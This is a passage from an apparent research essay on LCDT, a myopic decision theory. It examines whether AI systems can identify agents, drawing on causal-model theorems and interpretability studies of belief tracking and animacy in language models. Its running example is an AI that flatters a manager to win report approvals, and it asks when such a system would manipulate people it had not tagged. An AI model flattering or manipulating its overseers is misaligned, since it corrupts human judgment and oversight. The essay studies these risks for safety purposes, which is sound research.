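This leaves a choice, a payout and their mechanisms, with a terminal arrow from the payout rule to the policy. Everitt's reply works well for behaviour that repeats often enough for learning to settle, but it doesn't help with a decision that someone makes once. Another commenter on *Discovering Agents* pointed out that people can change their policy in the middle of an interaction, in response to a single event. In that case, how fast something changes no longer distinguishes a mechanism from an ordinary variable.

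### When only the training process adapts

A policy that developers have fixed after training generally fails the test. If they change the consequences of its actions, it keeps producing the same outputs until they retrain it. Kenton and colleagues accept this result and generally don't classify such a policy as an agent. They do classify the training process as one, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

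They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. In his reply to Carey, Everitt extended this to spinal reflexes, which inherit their agency from evolution. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

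This choice affects which arrows LCDT cuts. Suppose the manager in the report example is an AI overseer with fixed weights. If the test covers only the deployed overseer, it may find no decision. LCDT then has no arrow to cut, and the system sends the flattering report. The test could also miss the system's own later decisions once its weights stop changing. Including the training process would fix both problems, but the test would then also count thermostats and anything else that somebody designed for a purpose as agents.

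A language model with fixed weights may still act differently after reading that the consequences of its actions have changed. The paper counts humans as agents partly because an experimenter can tell them the same thing. A modeller could describe the model's changed behaviour as a new policy, or as the old policy with a new input. The same choice arises for a person, so the test can't distinguish the person from the language model until someone settles Carey's question about what counts as a policy.

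### Judging by behaviour alone

Other researchers have tried to identify agents by how well goals explain what a system does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of explanation for a trajectory. A device reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness. An agent mostly takes the best action for some goal. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

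P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + B)

where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the possible goals, and B is their probability averaged over the possible devices. Each average uses prior weights.

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so a lower score means a better explanation.

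| What the object does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the object that goes straight to the balloon, the difference of 6.85 amounts to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. Neither explanation fits random movement well, but the method still gives a 92% probability of a device because it compares only agent and device.

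The result also depends on which kinds of agent the method allows for. In one case, an object headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device explanation scored 64.49, where lower is better. The agent explanation scored 92.14 when agents had to keep a single goal, so the object looked like a device, but it scored 30.30 when agents could change goals, so the object looked very much like an agent.

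Kenton and colleagues had two objections to this approach. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour can already be described so briefly that naming a goal can't shorten the description. The method also looks only at what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. However, it can recognise agency in a fixed policy. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play strongly without searching ahead, and the goal of winning at Go is much shorter to describe than the network's weights. A method that tags such a network as an agent could also tag a fixed AI overseer, which the intervention test might miss.

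MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better the hypothesis that a system pursues a given utility predicts its choices than random guessing does. For a single decision with n options,

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)], where π_β(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × E[U | d, s])

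Here, s is what the system observes, d is its choice, and the outer average is over its actual behaviour. β measures how reliably the hypothetical agent picks better options. Trying every value of β allows for agents that pursue a goal imperfectly.

Their example is a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 80%, for an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing each side with equal probability gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because MEG measures how strongly behaviour depends on a utility, regardless of direction.

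MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG in a simulated grid with a cliff and a windy path to a goal. For policies optimal for the task, the score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 as the goal area grew from one square to three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They took the overall decline as a sign that success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying to do it. When they had the method search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 35, because the policies kept heading for the nearest part of the goal area.

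MacDermott and Everitt also worked on *Discovering Agents*, which the later paper criticises for never defining what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can write the mouse example with mechanism variables or with ordinary ones. The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* find an agent only in the first version, although the two are essentially the same causal model. MEG gives both versions the same score.

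But MEG can't always distinguish pursuing a goal from acting out of habit, a weakness that interventions could expose. While the cheese is mostly on the right, the mouse on the ice and a mouse that goes right purely out of habit both always go right, and both score 0.69 for pursuing cheese. Moving the cheese to the left separates them, because only the cheese-seeking mouse changes direction. Recalculating MEG after the move would not be enough, because the habitual mouse would now avoid the cheese perfectly and score 0.69 again. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of MEG, which would give the habitual mouse −0.69, and they leave the use of interventions to future work.

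MEG also depends on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy scores as maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so the paper says that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very informative. A low score may only mean that the chosen variables left out what the system was pursuing.

### Later attempts

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates a model's goal-directedness from its ability by comparing its performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than chance. In a block-stacking task, a model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows. The score is useful for studying learned agency but less useful for placing tags, because researchers must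 already know the task and treat the model as something that could pursue it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. Their best argument is that a system's behaviour may not show how finely to specify its goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. This ambiguity matters less for LCDT, because applying its rule requires knowing that the mouse is deciding, but not what it wants.

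They also argue that measurement becomes intractable when agents influence one another. In their example, two mice choose simultaneously and each choice depends on the other, which creates a loop in the causal graph. Mechanised graphs avoid this problem by placing the loop between the mice's policies, where loops are allowed. Predicting what the mice will do can still take time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

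According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), interventions could in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, but only if the observer sees everything relevant and can freely design new environments, and the agent acts optimally in all of them. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. It also cites a 2025 proof that mistakes in an agent's beliefs about the world limit what an observer can infer about its goals. For example, a mouse that hadn't noticed the cheese move would keep going right, and an observer who saw only its behaviour could conclude that it didn't want cheese.

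## Theorems on what a capable learner must represent

A learner that still predicts the mouse's behavior correctly after the cheese moves must have learned, in some form, that mice follow cheese. Two theorems make this kind of inference precise. They start from how well a system performs and derive what it must have learned about its environment, whatever its design or training.

The idea that a capable learner must model its environment goes back to Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, and that such a function can be trivial. This is much weaker than the claim people often cite the theorem to prove, that anything controlling a system must contain a model of it.

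### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt consider a system that makes one decision and receives a utility. The decision must not influence any other variable that affects the utility. A forecaster fits this description if nobody acts on its forecasts.

Someone then changes the environment by "local interventions", which alter a variable without reference to any other variable, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant to it or switching yes to no. A mixture applies one of several of these changes at random, with known probabilities. The system knows which mixture is in force but cannot practise under it. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

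Suppose that the system's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment. Then, for almost every environment, its policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that influence its utility, with errors

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where P is the true probability and P′ the recovered one. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and it grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. With no regret, the recovered model is exact, arrows included. With some regret, it can miss weak arrows but never contains a false one.

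The theorem also assumes that the best decision depends on the environment, because if one action were always best, a system could choose it without learning anything about the environment. "Almost every" excludes environments with exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

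### A manager who responds to audits

An example with invented numbers shows how choices can reveal a probability. A system forecasts whether a manager will approve a report. It scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one, and the manager never sees the forecast. The manager approves 70% of reports normally but only 20% when head office announces an audit. An observer knows the scoring rule and the two variables, audit and approval, but must infer the percentages from the forecasts.

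If head office announces an audit, the system forecasts a rejection. The observer learns only that the approval rate is below 50%. To find the number, the observer sets up a mixture. With probability q, head office announces an audit and the manager decides freely. Otherwise, someone forces an approval. If a is the unknown approval rate under an audit, the two forecasts score

"approve": qa + (1 − q)

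"reject": q(1 − a)

These are equal when a = 1 − 1/(2q). As the observer raises q from 0, the forecast switches from "approve" to "reject" at q = 0.625, which gives a = 0.2.

For the case without an audit, the observer mixes free decisions with forced rejections. The forecast now switches at q = 0.714, so the approval rate is 1/(2q) = 0.7. This differs from the rate with an audit, so the observer draws an arrow from audit to approval. A last round of mixtures, with audits happening at their usual frequency, would give the overall approval rate. If that were 45%, the observer could infer that audits occur half the time, which would complete the model.

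A system with some regret gives a less precise answer. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, its forecast under an audit could switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and 0.656, so the observer could place the approval rate only between 0.16 and 0.24. The observer could therefore miss a drop of two percentage points caused by the audit. Richens and Everitt tested their method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when regret was relatively high, they recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing.

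### Reaching goals with many steps

The second theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that the environment has finitely many states and that any state can be reached from any other through some sequence of actions. They also assume that the system always sees the full current state and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

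Here, δ is a failure rate. For every goal up to depth n, the system must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best policy would achieve. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition to within

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for n greater than 1, where P̂ is the estimate. The proof reads P off from a series of either-or goals.

In the earlier example, a manager approves a plain report with probability 0.3. Suppose a system can aim for either at most k approvals from ten plain reports or more than k. The two goals require different first moves, so the first move shows which goal the system has picked.

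| k | At most k approvals | More than k approvals | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most 3 |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most 4 |

The system changes goals at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 3/10, or 0.3. This method works even if the system isn't optimal. Changing one step early, at k = 2, would give it a 38% chance of success when 62% was available, which is a failure rate of 0.38. Any system with a lower failure rate must therefore change at k = 3.

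Ten trials correspond to a depth of 21, and the theorem then guarantees an error of at most 0.145 for an optimal system. With 1,000 trials, the error is at most about 0.02 even for a system that succeeds only half as often as it could. Even a system that often fails therefore needs an accurate model to do this well on long goals.

A system can still fail to learn rare responses. Suppose a manager responds to one report in a hundred by calling the police about the system. If the system's goals cover only ten reports, its best bet is that the manager won't call the police, so the estimated probability of a call is zero. A system could therefore model people's ordinary behaviour well without knowing how they react in unusual cases, some of which matter most for safety.

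Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171, for systems trained on 500 steps and questioned about short goals, to 0.031, for systems trained on 10,000 steps and questioned about long ones. The procedure worked even though every system failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, the researchers had built each system around an explicit learned model, so the experiment supports the extraction procedure but doesn't show that a system built without such a component would acquire a model.

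### Why the second theorem exempts myopic systems

Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for a system that pursues only goals it must reach immediately after its first action. Even if the system is optimal, its choices don't narrow the possible values of any single transition probability, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the goal. A system that gives a manager a flattering report instead of a plain one to get an approval might know that flattery raises the approval rate from 30% to 80%. But the flattering report would also be an optimal choice if both reports had the same chance of approval.

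A myopic system can still learn an excellent model from training on prediction, but its choices would not prove that it has one.

The exemption covers myopia about time, but LCDT allows long plans and ignores influence on agents. An LCDT system instead escapes the theorem because it performs badly at goals that depend on people. Suppose the system can either send the plain report and earn 10 if the manager approves, or take a sure payment. A CDT system takes any payment above 3, which reveals an approval rate of 0.3. An LCDT system whose prior gives equal weight to the plain and flattering reports fixes the approval rate at 0.55, so it takes the payment only if it exceeds 5.5. An observer would infer from these choices that the system assigns plain reports a 55% chance of approval.

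Richens and colleagues note that if a system chooses well according to its own model, their procedure recovers that model, even where it is wrong about the world. Applied to an LCDT system, the procedure should therefore recover the altered model, not the accurate one used for learning. To check the accurate model, developers would have to examine it directly.

A myopic system can still need a good model. The 2024 theorem covers a single decision with no later consequences, and the system has to learn a model because it must do well across varied environments. This suits the intended use of LCDT, where a system predicts HCH's answers without influencing them. If it had to predict them well under every local change to what produces them, it would need a causal model of the human, and developers would not have to train it on long-term goals to get one.

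### Modelling people's responses without tagging people

If the environment contains people and some of the changes affect their incentives, a system with low regret must have learned how people respond. In the audit example, the forecasts can't stay accurate unless the system has learned, in some form, that audits lower approvals. This argument is a firmer reason to expect knowledge about people than the argument from economy, because it doesn't depend on the learner's memory or computing power.

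However, the model must include the incentive as a variable. The 2024 theorem assumes that mechanisms are independent. The mouse on the ice violated that assumption, and a manager who adapts to a new audit policy also violates it unless the model includes the policy.

Neither theorem implies that the system tags anyone as an agent. In the 2024 theorem, only the system's own decision has a decision node. The manager's approval is a chance variable, like the weather. The recovered model would be the same if the manager were replaced by a stamping machine wired to respond to audits in the same way, so the theorem doesn't require the system to tell the two apart.

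Neither theorem shows that the system stores its model as a graph. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, but they say explicitly that this does not show the system uses the model, for example to plan. A huge table listing the best first move for every goal would satisfy their theorem. An observer could work out from the table that the manager approves 30% of plain reports, but the table has no variable for the approval, and so no arrow into it for LCDT to cut.

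A defender of LCDT could propose computing the tags afterwards. Developers would extract the causal model and then run the adaptation test from *Discovering Agents* on it. This is the most promising way to get from these theorems to tags, but it has several obstacles:

- The observer in the 2024 theorem already knows which variables to ask about. If those are a thousand parts of a manager, the extracted model describes the parts.
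- The recovered graph has no loops, whereas two people whose policies respond to each other form a loop between mechanisms.
- Goals alone may not reveal the direction of an arrow. Richens and colleagues show that a system can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If two managers decide in the same time step, the system needn't know which one follows the other's lead.

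The assumptions also fit people badly. The 2025 theorem assumes that the system sees the full state and that the transition probabilities never change, but a manager has moods the system can't see and behaves differently after learning from experience. The 2024 theorem excludes systems whose decisions influence the environment, which are the only ones that could manipulate anybody.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 result to sequences of decisions that do influence the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the other theorem to systems that act partly at random and see only part of the state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes low average regret on prediction tasks instead of a limit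 on the worst case.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* also drops both original theorems' assumption that the system receives an explicit label for its task or environment. Without the label, the system has only its own experience to rely on, so its memory must contain whatever it has learned about the situation. This is closer to dealing with people, who seldom announce that their incentives have changed. These extensions make it more plausible that a real system would have to model people's responses.

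### What an observer still can't predict

The 2024 theorem recovers the whole model because the observer sees the system's choices under every mixture of changes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can infer from one environment or a few. They assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment.

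In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the patient's blood pressure also affects the outcome. The AI then has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models match the training data exactly but make different predictions for these new patients. The models' definitions imply the following chances of a good outcome.

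| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the other model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who has seen only the training environment can't tell which treatment the AI will choose for the new patients. More data from the same environment would not help, because both models already fit it perfectly.

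Bellot and colleagues call a system "weakly predictable" if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and "strongly predictable" if only one decision remains. They derive exact conditions for both when the new environment fixes some variables at known values. Prediction tends to be easier when those values were common in training, and data from more environments narrows the range of possible models. But if the system knows that something has changed but not how, no amount of data from the old environment lets an observer rule out any decision.

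The analysis also covers a system that has learned a goal other than the one its developers measure. Without an assumption about how the two goals are related, an observer again can't rule anything out from the system's behaviour in training. If the goals are closely related, the observer can still derive some limits, though weaker ones.

These results assume a system that acts on its whole model, so they don't directly cover LCDT. Under LCDT, it is also unknown which variables have tags. Suppose developers test a system on fifty managers, giving it a chance to flatter each one, and it always sends the plain report. It may have tagged all managers, or only those who resemble the fifty. Both fit the test results, but in the second case the system would flatter an untagged manager whenever doing so served its goal. Testing more kinds of manager would rule out some tagging patterns, but developers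 would have to look inside the model to check the tags themselves.

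## Experiments on whether trained predictors represent agents

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* suggests that language models would tag agents by default. The most direct test is to look inside trained networks, although what researchers find there is hard to interpret. These experiments partly support the suggestion. Language models track what characters in a story believe and distinguish people from things, but there is much less evidence that they store this information in a form LCDT could use.

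A usable tag would have to meet four requirements:

1. It covers people, institutions and software, because a system could gain by influencing any of them.
2. It holds in cases unlike those in the training data.
3. The model's own predictions depend on it. Otherwise a wrong tag would make no prediction worse, and nothing in training would correct it.
4. A procedure outside the model can locate it, so that LCDT can cut the right arrows.

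### A network that learned to predict simple agents

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict how small artificial agents would move around an 11-by-11 grid. Each grid had walls and four coloured objects, and each agent preferred one object. ToMnet used a few of an agent's past episodes to summarise its character in a short list of numbers. It summarised the agent's behaviour so far in the current episode in a second list, and used both lists to predict the agent's next move, the object it would take and the squares it would visit.

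In one experiment the agents were themselves trained neural networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some could both see and remember. ToMnet learned from 120 agents and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones, without labels for their kind. It correctly predicted that blind agents would walk until they hit a wall, agents without memory would take whatever they came across, and agents with memory would explore. When Rabinowitz and colleagues removed the two summaries, the predictions got worse.

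At first the researchers could see no structure in the list of numbers that described an agent's character. When they penalised ToMnet for storing more information than it needed, the lists fell into groups by the agent's kind and preferred object. The agents without memory also split into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one circling the grid clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

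Rabinowitz and colleagues then adapted the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists give to children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. In the grid version, an agent saw its preferred object but had to visit another square before going back for it. When the agent reached that square, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only a five-by-five window of squares, while ToMnet could see the whole grid.

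Agents kept heading back to the old place unless they could see the swap. ToMnet predicted this behaviour, even when it was trained without any swaps. Its predictions were less precise about where an agent's view ended, and they overestimated the effect of distant swaps on behaviour. When agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet inferred each agent's range from its past behaviour.

This is good evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a model of what other agents know. ToMnet meets the third and fourth requirements because the researchers gave it a separate place for the summaries and made the predictions depend on them. A language model has such a place only if training happens to create one.

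ToMnet also did not have to identify which things were agents, because its input singled out one moving thing in each grid, and everything else was a wall or an object. Rabinowitz and colleagues listed distinguishing animate from inanimate things as a problem for future work.

### Reading and changing beliefs in a language model

Probing means training a simple classifier to read some fact from a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Activation steering means adding a chosen pattern to those activations and seeing whether the output changes. Researchers often need both, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, warns that this risk grows with more complex probes.

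*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) applied both methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. In one of the stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The model then received a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and the probes had to predict from its activations whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

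The probes read the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting what Noor believed, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the best heads towards the pattern for "the character believes this, and it is false". As a control, they steered heads in random directions. The scores below are for questions about a character's belief, and the last column counts stories in which the model got both versions right.

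| | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The result for Mistral is convincing, but the one for DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat is not. A model that ignores what the character saw gives the same answer to both versions of a story, so it gets exactly one right. Calculated from the scores, the share of stories with exactly one right answer fell from 66% to 35% when Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral, but rose from 46% to 61% when they steered DeepSeek. Steering seems to have made DeepSeek more likely to say that a character was mistaken, whether or not the character had seen the change.

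The direction found with belief questions also helped somewhat on other questions. When Zhu and colleagues asked what the character would do next, steering along this direction raised the share of stories for which Mistral answered both versions correctly from 26% to 33%. When the model had to infer a belief from an action, the share rose from 16% to 22%. Steering along random directions changed neither figure. DeepSeek improved from 31% to 37% on predicting actions but did not improve on inferring beliefs. The direction depended mainly on the words for what the character wanted, what happened, and whether the character saw it, which is the information a reader would need to answer the questions.

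These probes locate a belief once researchers have chosen whose belief to look for. Zhu and colleagues chose the main character of each story and labelled the training examples accordingly. The test did not require the model to treat Noor and the milk pitcher as different kinds of thing, a difference that an agent tag would have to record.

### How a larger model matches beliefs to characters

Probes can show that a belief is present without showing how the model works it out. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces those steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is about ten times the size of the two models Zhu and colleagues used. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. If neither can see what the other is doing,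 the correct answer about the other's container is "unknown".

By Prakash and colleagues' account, the model handles such a story in four steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an internal marker for whether it came first or second.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the markers of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question names a character and a container, it uses their markers to find the matching drink's marker.
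4. It uses that marker to look up the word for the drink.

They tested this by copying activations from one story into another. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". The other story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so the right answer there is "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the activations at the end of the question from the other story into the original, at any of layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original. The copied activations must therefore have represented something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Copying from layers after 56 produced "tea", because by then the model had already retrieved the word.

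This is stronger evidence than steering, because the proposed mechanism predicted a surprising answer and the model gave it. Prakash and colleagues used 80 stories for each test, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results explain only its correct answers. They also report finding the mechanism in a second set of stories and in two other models, the larger being Llama-3.1-405B.

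The mechanism they found tracks which things belong together. Bob, his container and his beer all get the same kind of marker, so the marker doesn't identify Bob as the agent. The same steps could connect a vending machine to the drink it dispenses.

The model's treatment of sight comes closer to a concept of agency. When a sentence says that Bob can observe Carla, the model creates another marker, which it later uses to add what Carla knows to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a story where a character can see to one where the character can't, and the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Because each story had only two characters, they couldn't determine exactly what information the model retrieves at this step. They also didn't replace a character with a camera or a sensor, which would have shown whether the marker is specific to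 agents.

### Telling people from things

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) comes closest to testing for an agent tag. The researchers gave four open models pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The first would naturally end with a person, and the second with a thing or event. For each sentence, they compared a model's average preference for several hundred nouns for people with its average preference for a similar number of nouns for things. A model passed a pair only if it preferred the nouns for people in the first sentence and the nouns for things in the second, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B passed 45% to 50% of the 9,532 pairs.

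Punzo and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a subset of a model's internal connections that produces the behaviour, using only pairs that the model had passed. The smallest circuit they found that could restore 85% of the difference between a model's responses to the two sentences used 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Random sets of connections of the same size did worse by 86 to 94 percentage points. Removing the 20 most important connections destroyed nearly all of the effect, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage.

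The circuits therefore affect the models' predictions, and an outside procedure located them. But they work only for some sentences:

- With sentences from another collection and the same nouns, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 33% for Qwen to 95% for GPT-2.
- With the original sentences and names instead of common nouns, it ranged from 69% to 89%.
- With both changed, it fell to between 5% and 52%, although the complete models still scored 84% to 94%.

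The last result counts against finding tags in this way. The full models could still distinguish people from things, but the circuit identified as responsible often couldn't. If LCDT used such a circuit to decide which arrows to cut, it would miss people whom the full model classified correctly. Developers who tested the circuit only on familiar sentences would not notice these errors.

The circuits also depend heavily on verbs. "Examined" and "blinded" already differ in the model's earliest layer, before it has combined the verb with the rest of the sentence. Later layers turn that difference into a preference for one kind of noun. This shows that the model predicts what kind of word is likely to come next, but not that it attaches a label to a particular person already in the story, which LCDT would require.

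Punzo and colleagues used only nouns for people as their animate examples and took their inanimate examples from categories such as events, substances and artefacts. Neither group included animals, and there was no category for institutions. Equipment would count as an artefact even if it ran an AI system that made decisions.

The models' underlying concept may be more flexible than the circuits suggest. Punzo and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hanna and others, who found that language models adjust when a story brings a normally inanimate thing to life. This is encouraging because a tag must hold in unfamiliar cases, but the finding is about the models' behaviour and doesn't locate a tag.

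### Small changes to the false-belief test

Behavioural tests can cover models whose internals outsiders can't inspect, but they make it harder to tell why a model passes or fails. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which Michal Kosinski tested models on forty false-belief stories. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the stories for the study, so the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

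Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such stories. In a standard version, a bag contains popcorn but is labeled "chocolate", so a person who can't see inside believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but still attributed a false belief to the person in the changed ones. The review notes that a language model has never seen a transparent bag. GPT-3.5 may have failed because it didn't connect transparency with seeing, even if it understood that people believe what they see.

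GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but later work found the same pattern in other models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that earlier studies found language models respond to standard changes in what a character knows, though less reliably than people, and that they lose this ability when the story is changed slightly. Researchers still disagree about whether the test measures the same thing in a language model as in a child.

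*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) looked at newer models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5. Some of them recognised the test and wrote that it was a classic example, so they could have recalled the standard answer without working out what the character believed. The study argues that recall can't be the whole explanation, because the models also improved on other kinds of theory-of-mind task.

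Ullman's result matters less for LCDT than it may seem. GPT-3.5 was wrong about what the person believed, but it still attributed beliefs to the person. LCDT requires only that a model recognize that a person is making a decision, so a model could fail the transparent-bag test and still tag every person correctly.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model tags agents. A machine that sorts bags by their labels will put popcorn labelled as chocolate with the chocolate, and a language model can predict this in the same way that it predicts what the person will do. A better test would add that somebody has been switching the labels. A person who learns this will probably open the bag, while the machine will keep sorting by label. A model that predicted both would have learned the difference that *Discovering Agents* uses to define an agent, although it still might not store that difference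 as a tag.

The usual tests also make the model a spectator, as *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) points out. That study instead used a persuasion task, in which success depends on acting on what somebody else thinks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would lead someone to hold a particular belief. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success when the target belief was false were about a sixth of the odds when it was true. If it succeeded 80% of the time with true beliefs, for example, it would succeed about 39% of the time with false ones. Humans also found it harder to create false beliefs, so the gap probably isn't unique to language models.

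LCDT is meant to prevent such planning, but the pass rates don't show whether the model tags the other person's response as a decision.

### A test that nobody ran

The table compares the four studies that looked inside a network with the requirements for a usable tag.

| Study | Agents covered | Unfamiliar cases | Affects predictions | What an outside procedure can locate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
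| Rabinowitz and colleagues | Simulated agents in a grid | New agents, and swaps not seen in training | Yes, by design | A summary in a place built for it |
| Zhu and colleagues | Characters in stories | Partly, on related questions | Clearly in one model of two | The belief of a chosen character |
| Prakash and colleagues | Characters in stories | A second set of stories | Yes | Markers shared by characters and objects |
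| Punzo and colleagues | People | Often fails when sentences and answers both change | Yes | A circuit for one kind of sentence |

None of these studies tests an agent tag inside a causal model that a system uses for planning, and none covers institutions or software. All the language models in the table are open, and most are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model represents.

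The report example suggests one possible experiment. Researchers would look for something in the system's activations that marks the manager's approval as a person's decision. They would then use that marker to hold the predicted approval at 55%, whichever report the system was considering. If the marker worked as a tag, the system would switch to the plain report. When asked about reports somebody else had sent, it should still predict approval rates of 30% for plain ones and 80% for flattering ones, and the procedure should not affect its predictions about a stamping machine. Random changes of the same size to the activations would serve as a control.

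The steering Zhu and colleagues used would not be enough to implement LCDT. It changed the model's answers about what characters believe, whereas LCDT has to leave the system's knowledge accurate and alter only the calculation it uses to choose. A language model may use the same activations to predict how a manager will react and to decide what to write, and these two uses might be impossible to separate.

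Developers could avoid this problem by building a causal graph outside the language model and asking the model, in words, which variables are people's decisions. Language models evidently know about people, so this could plausibly work for a graph with a variable called "manager's approval", but it would be much less reliable if the variables came from training and had no names.

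## Whether training on prediction produces an agent

A language model can track what Noor believes is in the milk pitcher without having any aims that concern Noor or the milk. LCDT is a rule for choosing actions, so it doesn't restrict a predictor that never chooses its outputs for their effects. If training on prediction accidentally made the model an agent with aims, the model would choose by whatever rule training had produced, and there is no particular reason to expect that rule to be LCDT.

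Researchers have described three ways in which prediction could lead to agency:

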